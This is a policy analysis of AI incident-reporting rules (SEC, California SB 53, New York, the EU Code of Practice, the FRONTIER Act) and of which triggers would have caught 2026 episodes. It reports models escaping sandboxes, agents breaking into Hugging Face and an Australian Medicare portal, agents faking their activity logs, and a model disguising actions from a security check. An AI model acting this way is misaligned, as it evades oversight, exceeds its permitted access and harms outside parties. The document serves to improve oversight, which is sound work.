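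Industry groups have petitioned the SEC to rescind the item. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* lists responses from May 2025 onwards, including letters from a bank, manufacturers and consumer organisations. LexBlog notes that two of the commissioners opposed the rule when the SEC adopted it, and that Republican appointees now form the majority. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman asked for comments on reforming its broader disclosure rules. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association and four other groups replied in April that companies should go back to disclosing incidents under general principles. CNA still described the four-day rule as current law in September.

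### What investors would learn about an AI developer

OpenAI and Anthropic were private for most of 2026, so Form 8-K did not apply to them. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to sell shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI has delayed its offering to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Google's parent company and Meta have traded publicly for years. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, listed in June 2026.

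Even at a listed developer, the cyber item would cover only some of the events that a safety agency cares about. If hackers copied the weights of the company's best model, that would clearly be an unauthorised occurrence on its systems, and the loss to competitors would probably make it material. A capability gain doesn't fit the definition, because the company authorised its staff to train a better model. A model that escaped from a test and attacked a stranger's server would be a harder case. The escape might count as an incident on the developer's own systems, but the developer would still have to decide whether investors would care.

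The company's size makes that decision stranger. WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at the offering at around $1.5 trillion. California counts $1 billion of property damage from a single incident as a catastrophe if a model contributed to it in certain ways. Paying for all of that damage would cost Anthropic about 0.07% of its value at the offering. On the first day of trading, the shares fell from a high of $114.99 to about $95 within hours, cutting the company's market value by roughly $360 billion.

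The same $1 billion bill is much larger relative to profit: it would be more than 60% of the $1.6 billion in adjusted operating income that WLRN reports for the first half of the year. A catastrophe would also bring investigations, lawsuits and lost customers, and Anthropic would almost certainly have to report it. But the duty to report might not cover smaller events and near misses. An escaped model that shut down a hospital's computers for an afternoon would be a serious warning to the public, but might cost a company of this size too little to matter to its shareholders.

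Investors and the public also care about different effects of a capability gain. A model that doubles the speed of the company's research is good news for shareholders but may worry a safety official. The securities test of materiality would at best make the company report the effect on its profits. To require reports of danger, a legislature needs either a list of dangerous events or a new definition of what matters.

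### What has to happen before an AI incident report

Recent AI laws mostly list the incidents that must be reported. California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

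New York's original RAISE Act was broader. It covered events such as the theft of weights, a critical failure of safety controls or a model acting without a request, if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The 2026 amendment replaced this with a definition close to California's but kept New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours. Illinois' SB 315 also follows California's definition and appears to use New York's deadline.

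In the EU, signatories of the Code of Practice report serious incidents involving models that carry systemic risk. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Theft of the model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, as does a model copying itself out of the company's systems. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

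The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, drops the injury requirement from California's list of critical safety incidents. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count as an incident even if no one is injured, and so would "loss of control of such model". The rule on deception would still require a materially increased catastrophic risk.

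| Rule | What must have happened | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 1.05 | An unauthorised event on information systems that is material to investors | The company's decision that it is material | Four business days |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; theft of weights or loss of control that hurts someone; or dangerous deception of the developer | Discovery of the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
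| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | A death, another serious harm or a serious cyber breach in which the model played a part | Awareness of the model's involvement | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Catastrophic harm; any unauthorised access to weights; any loss of control; or dangerous deception of the developer | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

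Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer discovers that a contractor has copied the weights of an unreleased model, but nobody has been hurt. The developer would have to report the theft by 4 March under the FRONTIER Act, and by 6 March under the EU's Code if the Code covers the model. It would not have to file an incident report in California or New York. If the developer were publicly listed, it would also have to file a Form 8-K for investors within four business days of deciding that the theft was material.

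The FRONTIER Act's definition gives the earliest warning but could produce many trivial reports. Read literally, it covers an engineer who opens a folder of weights without permission and then closes it. The bill also leaves "loss of control" undefined, so a developer might not know whether the term covers an agent that ignores an instruction to stop and runs for another ten minutes. A regulation could settle most such questions, for example by excluding access by employees who copied nothing.

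The bill makes up for some weaknesses in its list. A report would have to state whether the incident involved a model in internal use, and members of the public could report incidents confidentially. California already accepts reports from the public, according to Cal OES. A report could also lead to action, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would also stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties, with the laws of California, New York and Illinois in mind. If Congress narrowed the definition during negotiations, the states might be unable to fill the gap.

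In another Senate proposal, two Democrats and two Republicans would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, which should make some of the state's incident data public. The first report may be very short. If it lists no incidents, that will be weak evidence that little went wrong, because a developer that lost a model's weights without anyone being hurt did not have to report it.

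None of these incident rules would require a report merely because a model had become more capable, even if it could now plan an attack on a power grid. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act does include dangerous abilities, but only certain kinds.

### A test for a material capability gain

A legislature could adapt the *TSC* test by replacing the investor with a public official. The rule might read:

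*A developer must report a capability gain if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable official responsible for public safety, knowing what the developer has already reported, would consider it important in deciding whether to act.*

"Act" would have to include modest steps, such as inspecting the developer's security, arranging an outside test or warning the operators of vulnerable systems. If it meant only stopping the model, the developer would rarely have to report before the danger was extreme.

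The reference to earlier reports serves the same purpose as the "total mix". The developer compares its current model with the last one it told the government about, not with last week's version, so small gains add up until they matter. This answers Kwon and Casper's objection that a company could make a small change every day and call each one immaterial.

When a capability gain is uncertain, the developer would weigh probability against magnitude, as in *Basic*, by considering how likely the ability is to be real, how likely someone is to cause harm with it before release, and how bad that harm could be. It would judge the ability with the model's refusals removed and with good tools, because someone who stole the model could remove the refusals and add the tools.

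#### A clear case

Suppose a developer's last report said that its model could complete two of 20 simulated attacks on company networks without human help. After a new round of reinforcement learning, the model completes 15 under the same conditions. Four hundred engineers already use it, and it has internet access.

This gain is material, even without a precise estimate of the damage it could do. The model has repeated the result across many attacks, so the ability is very probably real, and an official would want to know at once how well the company protects the weights and what the model can access. A list of dangerous capabilities would also have covered this case if the legislature had included cyberattacks and set the threshold low enough.

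#### A doubtful case

Suppose a developer runs a trial on whether its model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory procedure. Of 40 people using the new model, 12 succeed, compared with eight of 40 using the previous one. The success rate has risen from 20% to 30%, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +29 percentage points. The new model may be no better, or it may have more than doubled the success rate.

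Under securities law, a result can be material even if it isn't statistically significant. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a company that sold a cold remedy had received reports that users had lost their sense of smell. It argued that it could ignore the reports because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected statistical significance as a general test of materiality, because doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence and investors know it.

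Under *Matrixx*, the developer can't dismiss the trial, but the ruling doesn't settle whether this gain is material. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company's evaluators see a 30% chance that the improvement is real and large. If it is, it adds a one-in-1,000 chance each year that someone uses a stolen copy to start an outbreak costing society $500 billion. The expected cost to society is 0.3 × 0.001 × $500 billion, or $150 million a year.

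If the outbreak would reduce the value of a $1.5 trillion company by $300 billion, the expected loss to shareholders is $90 million, or 0.006% of the company's value. That is far too small to affect an ordinary investor's decision. But a danger with an expected cost of $150 million a year gives an official ample reason to read a two-page notice and ask for a larger trial.

The developer should therefore probably report. But the answer depends heavily on the one-in-1,000 figure, which nobody can measure, so two honest companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same trial. A company that chose one in a million would get an expected cost of $150,000 and might not report. A legislature could reduce the disagreement by creating a presumption that a gain is material if the developer's own evaluators see at least a 10% chance that the model has crossed a listed threshold. The general test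 would then matter mainly for abilities not on the list.

### Flexibility and delay

The main advantage of the general test is that it covers events nobody anticipated. A legislature listing reportable capabilities in 2023 might have included biological weapons and cyberattacks but left out a model's ability to recognise when it is being evaluated, which makes every other evaluation less reliable. Under a materiality test, the developer would have to report that ability as soon as a reasonable official would care about it. A company also cannot avoid this test by staying just below a published score.

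The drawback is that the developer chooses when to decide that an event is material. Yahoo's handling of a breach before Item 1.05 existed shows how long disclosure can be delayed. In December 2014, its security team learned within days of the theft that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of users. Yahoo didn't tell investors until September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon, which then cut the price by $350 million. The SEC fined Yahoo's successor $35 million in 2018.

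A deadline that runs from the company's own decision that an event is material only partly limits delay. Suppose an evaluation ends on Monday 5 April 2027 with a worrying result, and the committee that judges materiality next meets on 3 May. If the company has four business days from that meeting, it can report as late as 7 May, 32 days after the evaluation ended. It could argue that the delay was reasonable because it followed its normal procedure. If the deadline instead ran from when staff learned facts that supported a reasonable belief, as in the FRONTIER Act, the company would have until 8 April.

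Late reports would also be harder to detect than they are under securities law. A cyberattack on a listed company often becomes known anyway, because customers complain or the thieves publish the data. Investors can then sue, and their lawyers can ask who knew what and when. A capability gain inside a laboratory may never become known unless an employee speaks up. To decide whether an event mattered, judges in securities cases can also look at how share prices moved when the news came out, and they have decades of cases on what investors care about. An AI agency would begin with no record of what its officials consider important.

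Starting the clock at reasonable belief would help, but it would also push developers to report everything. An evaluator who has seen one odd result doesn't yet know whether the model has a new ability or the scoring program has a bug. Experience with Form 8-K suggests a compromise. The developer could file a short preliminary notice within 72 hours of a credible result, much as companies use Item 8.01 before they finish assessing an incident. It would then have ten more days to decide whether the gain was material and either complete the report or withdraw the notice and explain why. In the April example, the government would have the preliminary notice by 8 April and a decision by 18 April.

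The law should also require developers to keep a dated record of each result they considered reporting but decided not to. Without one, an investigator would have to reconstruct the decision from old messages, and a company could later claim that nobody had thought the result important. Keeping the record would take little extra work, because evaluators already write up their tests. The agency could publish anonymised examples of gains that it did and did not consider material, so that after a few years developers could compare new results with these examples instead of relying on their lawyers' guesses.

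Even with these limits, the general test would work badly as the only trigger. A developer that wants to delay will find reasons why an uncertain result does not matter yet, and a judge may find those reasons plausible. The test is more useful as a supplement to reporting duties that start on fixed dates or at recorded events, such as a training run or the first internal use. The agency would learn from those reports that a model exists and who is responsible for it, and the developer would have to explain any long silence about what the model can do.

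## Which triggers would have caught the episodes of 2026?

California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026. Over the next nine months, Anthropic and OpenAI had at least six models or incidents that an early-warning law should have brought to the government's attention. California's law probably did not require an incident report on any of them, and the New York and Illinois laws do not apply until 2027. Five of the six cases involve OpenAI, and most of the dates come from the company's own accounts.

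### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic's staff used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days, from 24 February to 7 April, before the company announced it and gave it to selected cybersecurity partners. It is not known what day Anthropic first learned how good the model was at finding software flaws. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes one test, which it dates only to April. A researcher challenged an early version to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did that and also built itself a route to the wider internet.

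California required Anthropic to publish a transparency report by the day its partners got access, and to submit a summary of any assessment Anthropic had made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the state heard about the model in March.

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began rolling out the model two days later. The date of the first worrying test result is unknown, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a model from the same family was already running on 19 July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a significant number of workloads stayed paused in August while OpenAI moved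 them to more secure systems.

OpenAI had to issue a transparency report by 3 September, when outside customers got access. The public learned of the danger 27 days earlier because OpenAI chose to announce it.

### The long-horizon model and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also built a model to work on hard problems for very long periods without help, and gave a limited number of staff access to it. Around May, the company announced that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. On 20 July, it disclosed that it had paused internal use of the model because of failures its evaluations had missed.

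In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and then posted the results on a public website, as the benchmark's instructions asked. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cited it, so outsiders were building on the model's work before they had any account of how the model got out.

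The dates of the failures and of the pause are unknown. OpenAI says only that it began restoring access "several weeks" before 20 July.

Nobody was hurt, so California could have required an incident report only if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around the company's controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In another case, the model disguised its actions from an automatic security check but told its user it was doing so. That is hard to call deceiving the developer, even though the check failed.

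The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model behaved deceptively in internal tests. It is unknown when OpenAI began training the model, first used it or saw those results. The company owed no transparency report because it did not release the model, and deception in a test designed to produce it does not count as an incident under California law.

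### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models it did not intend to release. It meant to keep many of the AI agents in these runs off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. Late that month, an internal team noticed such cases and saw an agent using an improvised message board.

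On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, but Axios reports that they decided not to stop the evaluation. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. By 8 July it had rebuilt the service and restarted its cybersecurity tests, and the agents got out again that day.

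From 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test they were taking. One of the research models did most of this. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, nine days after it began, and told the public on 21 July.

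Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The reason is less clear. KQED says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas this test measured hacking. They think a materially higher risk of catastrophe would be harder to show, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

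Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena also doubted whether anyone could show that the agents had deceived OpenAI. On 26 August, METR published evidence that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception easier to establish. But that was 37 days after OpenAI made the connection, and California's deadline is 15 days from discovery. This illustrates Arnold and Llerena's objection that the law makes a developer decide difficult questions before it reports, when reporting is meant to help answer them. Singer and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

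An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had informed law enforcement and other authorities. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger California's law either.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an unreleased OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked some of its requests. The model found a way around the block and reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names but, as far as OpenAI could tell, no patient records.

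The Australian government did not notice the Medicare breach. OpenAI found it while searching old records after the Hugging Face attack, and had documented it internally by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI emailed an address for public tip-offs on 10 September, and that the agency's security staff read the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email, and the public found out on 24 September.

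The government received its first notice 83 days after the breach, by Australian dates. (The figure of 84 uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email.) Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and 29 passed afterwards. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports him saying that the company had learned it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

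California law required no incident report because the breach injured nobody. US data-breach laws mostly concern personal information, which the model apparently did not access. Australia is still considering a mandatory reporting regime for AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome one.

### Seven triggers and six cases

How each trigger performs depends on its wording. The table assumes these versions:

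- **Sale:** a report by the day a third party gets access for anything other than testing.
- **Capability held:** a report within seven days of evidence that a model may have passed a listed threshold for cyberattacks.
- **Expected gain:** a report before any training run with at least a 10% chance of taking a model past that threshold.
- **Internal use:** a report when staff first use a model for ordinary work, as opposed to testing it.
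- **First outside connection:** a report before the developer gives a model any route to outside systems.
- **Training start:** a report 30 days before a large run, including reinforcement learning on a model that is already large.
- **Incident:** a report within 72 hours of staff having reason to believe that a model has got around its controls or entered a system without permission, even if nobody is hurt.

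For the long-horizon model, Hugging Face and Medicare episodes, "before" and "after" are relative to the misconduct. For Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, they are relative to the public announcements of 7 April and 7 August, and for GPT-6.1 Astra, to the decision to shelve it.

| Trigger | Mythos Preview | Long-horizon model | Hugging Face | Medicare | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
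| Sale | Same time | After, if ever | Never, for the main model | After, if ever | After | Never |
| Capability held | Probably before | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About the same time | Probably before |
| Expected gain | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably before |
| Internal use | Before | Before | No, because it was a test | No, because it was a test | Unknown | Unknown |
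| First outside connection | Unknown | Unknown | Before, on a broad definition | Probably before | Unknown | Unknown |
| Training start | Probably before | Probably before | Probably before | Probably before | Probably before | Probably before |
| Incident | Unclear | After | Before, because of earlier warnings | After | Only for a related model | Unclear |

The sale trigger has the worst record. It would not have produced a report before the event in any of the six cases, and in two it would have produced none at all, because the models involved had no release date. One of those models attacked another company, and OpenAI was worried enough about the other to keep it from customers.

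We mostly can't tell whether an expected-gain trigger would have caught these episodes, because neither company has published a forecast for the models involved. For GPT-6.1 Astra, though, it seems safe to assume at least a 10% chance of passing the Critical threshold, since OpenAI had already rated the model before it Critical or was about to. For the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, a forecast might well have shown little expected gain, because the model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

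### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

An incident trigger could have produced a report before the attack on Hugging Face's servers, which began on 11 July. Smaller incidents had occurred at OpenAI weeks earlier, and staff noticed at least three of them. Whether the government would have heard in time depends on the reporting deadline.

| What staff noticed | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
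|---|---|---|
| Message board and unapproved internet access, by 31 May | 3 June | 15 June |
| Security alert, 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Security incident, opened 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |

With a 72-hour deadline, all three reports would have arrived before the attack. With California's 15 days, only the first would have.

The May warning was the most useful and the most likely to be overlooked. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. If the reporting clock started only when a senior manager understood the problem, the May warning would not have started it. A law could avoid this by treating what any team has seen as known to the company. Every evaluator would then need a simple way to pass on odd results, and the company would need someone to read them.

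The wording also has to cover a model that escapes its developer's controls before it breaches anyone else's. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reproduces the proposal. It would improve on the present law, but as a reporting trigger the same wording might have missed all three warnings, because they concerned OpenAI's own systems.

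It is less certain that an early report would have prevented the attack. In a report filed on the morning of 8 July, OpenAI would probably have said, accurately, that it had found the problem and rebuilt the service, but that would have been wrong by the evening. Officials would have needed to ask how the company knew the repair worked.

A report could still have shortened the incident. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, but OpenAI took another four days to find its connection to the break-in. During those four days, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's own research systems. An agency that already knew from a report about escaped agents at OpenAI could have called the company on 16 July.

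### Cases the developer did not notice

A shorter deadline would have helped less in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 12 August, the Australian government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did but still 57 days after the breach.

Better monitoring makes a larger difference. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and testing, and an alarm sounds if one misuses the internet. As a result, the company told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Finding old cases is much more expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has been using about 7,000 chips and spending more than $500,000 a day to search roughly 50 petabytes of records.

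Regulators also can't count on victims to detect these breaches. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, caught the intruders before OpenAI did. But Medicare's portal was outdated, and Kwon agreed that the breach there might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

A duty based on capability held also depends on what the developer has noticed. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the attack happened during the test, so a report based on the final result would have come after the harm.

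For GPT-6 Astra, the standard of proof matters most. A duty to report would have applied by 7 August if it began when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, but not until 1 September, two days before the rollout, if it required the formal rating.

### The exemption for testing

A reporting duty that begins with internal use would have covered Mythos Preview and the long-horizon model, because staff were using both for real work. In the two cases with outside victims, OpenAI was evaluating its models when they entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. An exemption for testing would have removed the duty unless staff also used those models for ordinary work.

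Without the exemption, labs would have to report on almost every model soon after training began. A narrower rule could exempt a test only while the model has no route to outside systems.

That rule would need a careful definition of a route. The Medicare model was doing research on the internet, so OpenAI could have reported the route in advance. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no permission to go online, but they could use an internal service that fetched software from the internet. A rule limited to direct access would not have required a report, but one that also covered this service would have required a report before the tests began, and that report would have pointed to the weak spot.

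### Reports on harmless runs

The training-start trigger has the best results in the table, but it would also have applied to many models that caused no trouble. OpenAI began training several research models in May and June, and a notice about the one that led the attack would have looked much like the others, describing an internal model of about the same scale as an existing one.

A notice that the Medicare model could browse the web would also have given Australia little reason to act. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government initially found the agents' contacts with the websites of three other public bodies "entirely normal".

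A duty to report each run, instead of each model, would be unworkable. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and by 6 October the company had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. If we take one billion runs and 100 incidents as round figures, about one run in ten million caused a reportable problem for an outsider.

A lab could also file capability reports on time and leave out the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. In a later analysis, OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during training that contributed to the Hugging Face model, and a notice limited to test scores would have omitted both.

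A fixed reporting schedule would have worked fairly well. Suppose developers had to report on the last day of each quarter, naming every model in use or under test and every known failure of their controls. The government would have heard about Mythos Preview a week before its announcement, and about OpenAI's May warning 11 days before the Hugging Face attack. It would have learned about the long-horizon model's failures about three weeks before the public did. The Medicare breach would not have been reported until 30 September, after the government had already learned of it.

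### What six cases cannot show

The six cases here are ones that developers disclosed or outsiders happened to discover. In July, KQED could name only two developers that had disclosed containment failures, OpenAI and Anthropic. By late September, Google and Meta had disclosed incidents too, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Scripps News reports that OpenAI also published six previously unreported incidents that month, from the preceding six months. OpenAI accounts for five of the six cases, which may reflect how much it has disclosed as well as how its models behave.

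Most of the evidence for when OpenAI's staff noticed the warnings also comes from the company itself. METR and Redwood Research agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI had responded. Mission Local reports that their review covered 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes the May warning.

That warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. Nobody has published how many similar alerts to OpenAI led to nothing, so the number of reports of harmless events that a 72-hour rule would produce is unknown. It could be a handful a year or several a day.

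A reporting duty would also have changed what people did. Staff who had to notify an agency about the 27 June alert might have examined it more closely and stopped the evaluation. They might instead have been slower to write down what they saw, knowing that a written record would start the time limit for reporting.

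## How can an outsider check that a reportable event has happened?

OpenAI supplied most of the dates in the 2026 episodes, so an authority checking whether a report was late would have had to rely on the company required to file it. Older reporting regimes have the same problem, and each has some way of discovering events that nobody reported.

### How older regimes find unreported events

A laboratory registered for select agents has to keep an inventory and a log of who handled each agent. Federal inspectors may arrive without notice and compare the freezers' contents with these records. This can reveal a missing vial, but not an infected worker, because an infection doesn't change the inventory. In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after helping to clean a chamber used to expose animals to the bacteria. The university should have told CDC immediately,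 but did so only in April 2007, after a small campaign group called the Sunshine Project requested its records under Texas's public information law. CDC suspended the university's work on select agents and found other violations, and the university paid a $1 million penalty.

FDA inspectors check drug trials by comparing the results a doctor submitted with the patients' medical records. But the health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the agency had inspected only about 1% of trial sites in fiscal years 2000 to 2005.

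In September 1999, an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA then found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious liver reactions in earlier volunteers, which should have halted the trial. NIH had its own reporting rule for gene therapy, and after the death it asked other researchers what they had seen. It learned of 691 serious adverse events in trials using the same type of virus, of which researchers had reported only 39 on time.

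A reactor is hard to build in secret, because neighbours, journalists and satellites can see the site. The NRC also stations inspectors at plants full time, during construction and afterwards. But inspectors can't look inside every part. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid ate through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining. Workers found the hole during repairs in March 2002. The previous autumn, the company had misled the NRC about how well it had inspected the lid. It later admitted that employees had done so knowingly, and paid $28 million.

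Listed companies must pay an outside auditor to examine their accounts every year. If the auditor finds a serious illegal act and management doesn't deal with it, section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act requires the auditor to report to the board, which then has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send the SEC its own report within another business day, even if the auditor resigns. The SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. Auditors still miss things. In 2002, WorldCom's internal audit team found that the company had recorded $3.8 billion of everyday costs as investments, which its outside auditor had accepted.

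People remember these cases partly because the routine checks failed, so the cases are little evidence of how often inspectors and auditors succeed. A records request, a death, a repair job and an internal audit exposed the events. Most of these would not expose a capability gain inside an AI lab, because public records laws don't apply to a private company's files and a gain need not hurt anyone or damage anything. Outsiders would have to depend much more on the company's own records and staff.

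### What an outsider could see inside an AI lab

An outsider first has to know that the model exists. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* criticises a Senate bill on this point. The bill would create a federal evaluation programme but requires no disclosure before training or internal use, so the government couldn't be confident of knowing what abilities companies were creating until they deployed the models publicly.

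#### Compute records

The software that assigns jobs to chips records when each job began and ended and how many chips it used. If labs had to report the start of a training run, these records would let an outsider verify that one had started. Other companies hold some of the same information, which makes the records harder to falsify. A cloud provider knows how many chips it rented out, and a utility knows how much electricity a data centre drew.

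An inspector could account for chips much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which supply 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. It reports 90 million hours for serving customers, 60 million for training runs it has already disclosed, 40 million for small experiments and 10 million idle. That leaves 16 million hours unexplained. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and the developer uses 40% of that capacity, the unexplained hours could supply 2.3 × 10^25 operations. A hidden run of that size would exceed the EU's threshold but not the American one.

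The developer could still record a training run as customer use. Electricity readings might reveal the mislabeling, because ordinary training draws steady power for weeks, while customer demand rises and falls with the time of day. Reinforcement learning would be harder to spot, because the model spends much of the run generating answers, as it does for customers.

#### Evaluation logs

A good log of a capability evaluation records the model version, date, tasks, tools and score. For a capability-held trigger, an outsider could use the log to find when the first result above the threshold appeared and compare that with the date of the report. For an expected-gain trigger, an outsider could use the logs to check how accurate the developer's earlier forecasts had been.

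The outsider also needs to know that the model in the log is the one staff are using. A developer can calculate a hash of each saved version, which is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single weight. Nobody can reconstruct the model from its hash, so the developer could send each hash to the agency when it saves the version. The agency could then tell if the developer later substituted a weaker model for inspection.

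An outsider who reads a company's test logs won't find the tests it decided not to run. Outsiders also need to examine the company's reasoning, not just its scores. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people using the model, which METR thought was little evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size and framing, among other problems.

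#### Access logs

Access logs record which accounts used a model, when, and with what permissions. They could verify the internal-use trigger by showing, for example, that the number of users rose from five researchers to 400 engineers in a week. Network logs could verify the first outside connection, and both kinds of log could help uncover stolen weights or an escaped agent. The logs are less informative about purpose, so a developer could call ordinary work "testing" unless an inspector compared the logs with the company's code and found that the model had written part of a product.

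The model may be able to tamper with the evidence, as OpenAI's agents did when they faked parts of their activity logs. METR argued in October that developers should treat their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. At a minimum, the logs should go to a separate system that the model can't reach.

#### Staff testimony

Employees can explain what the records mean. They may know that a "test" was a team's daily work, or that a manager cancelled an evaluation for fear of the result. Their testimony could help with any of the triggers, but it matters most for expected gains and internal use, which depend partly on what people believed and intended.

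Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists whistleblower protection among the main provisions of California's SB 53. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the whistleblower monthly updates.

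However, these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who saw a new model break into a server might not qualify, and a contractor would not. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but keeping quiet about a capability gain is legal if no law requires the company to report it.

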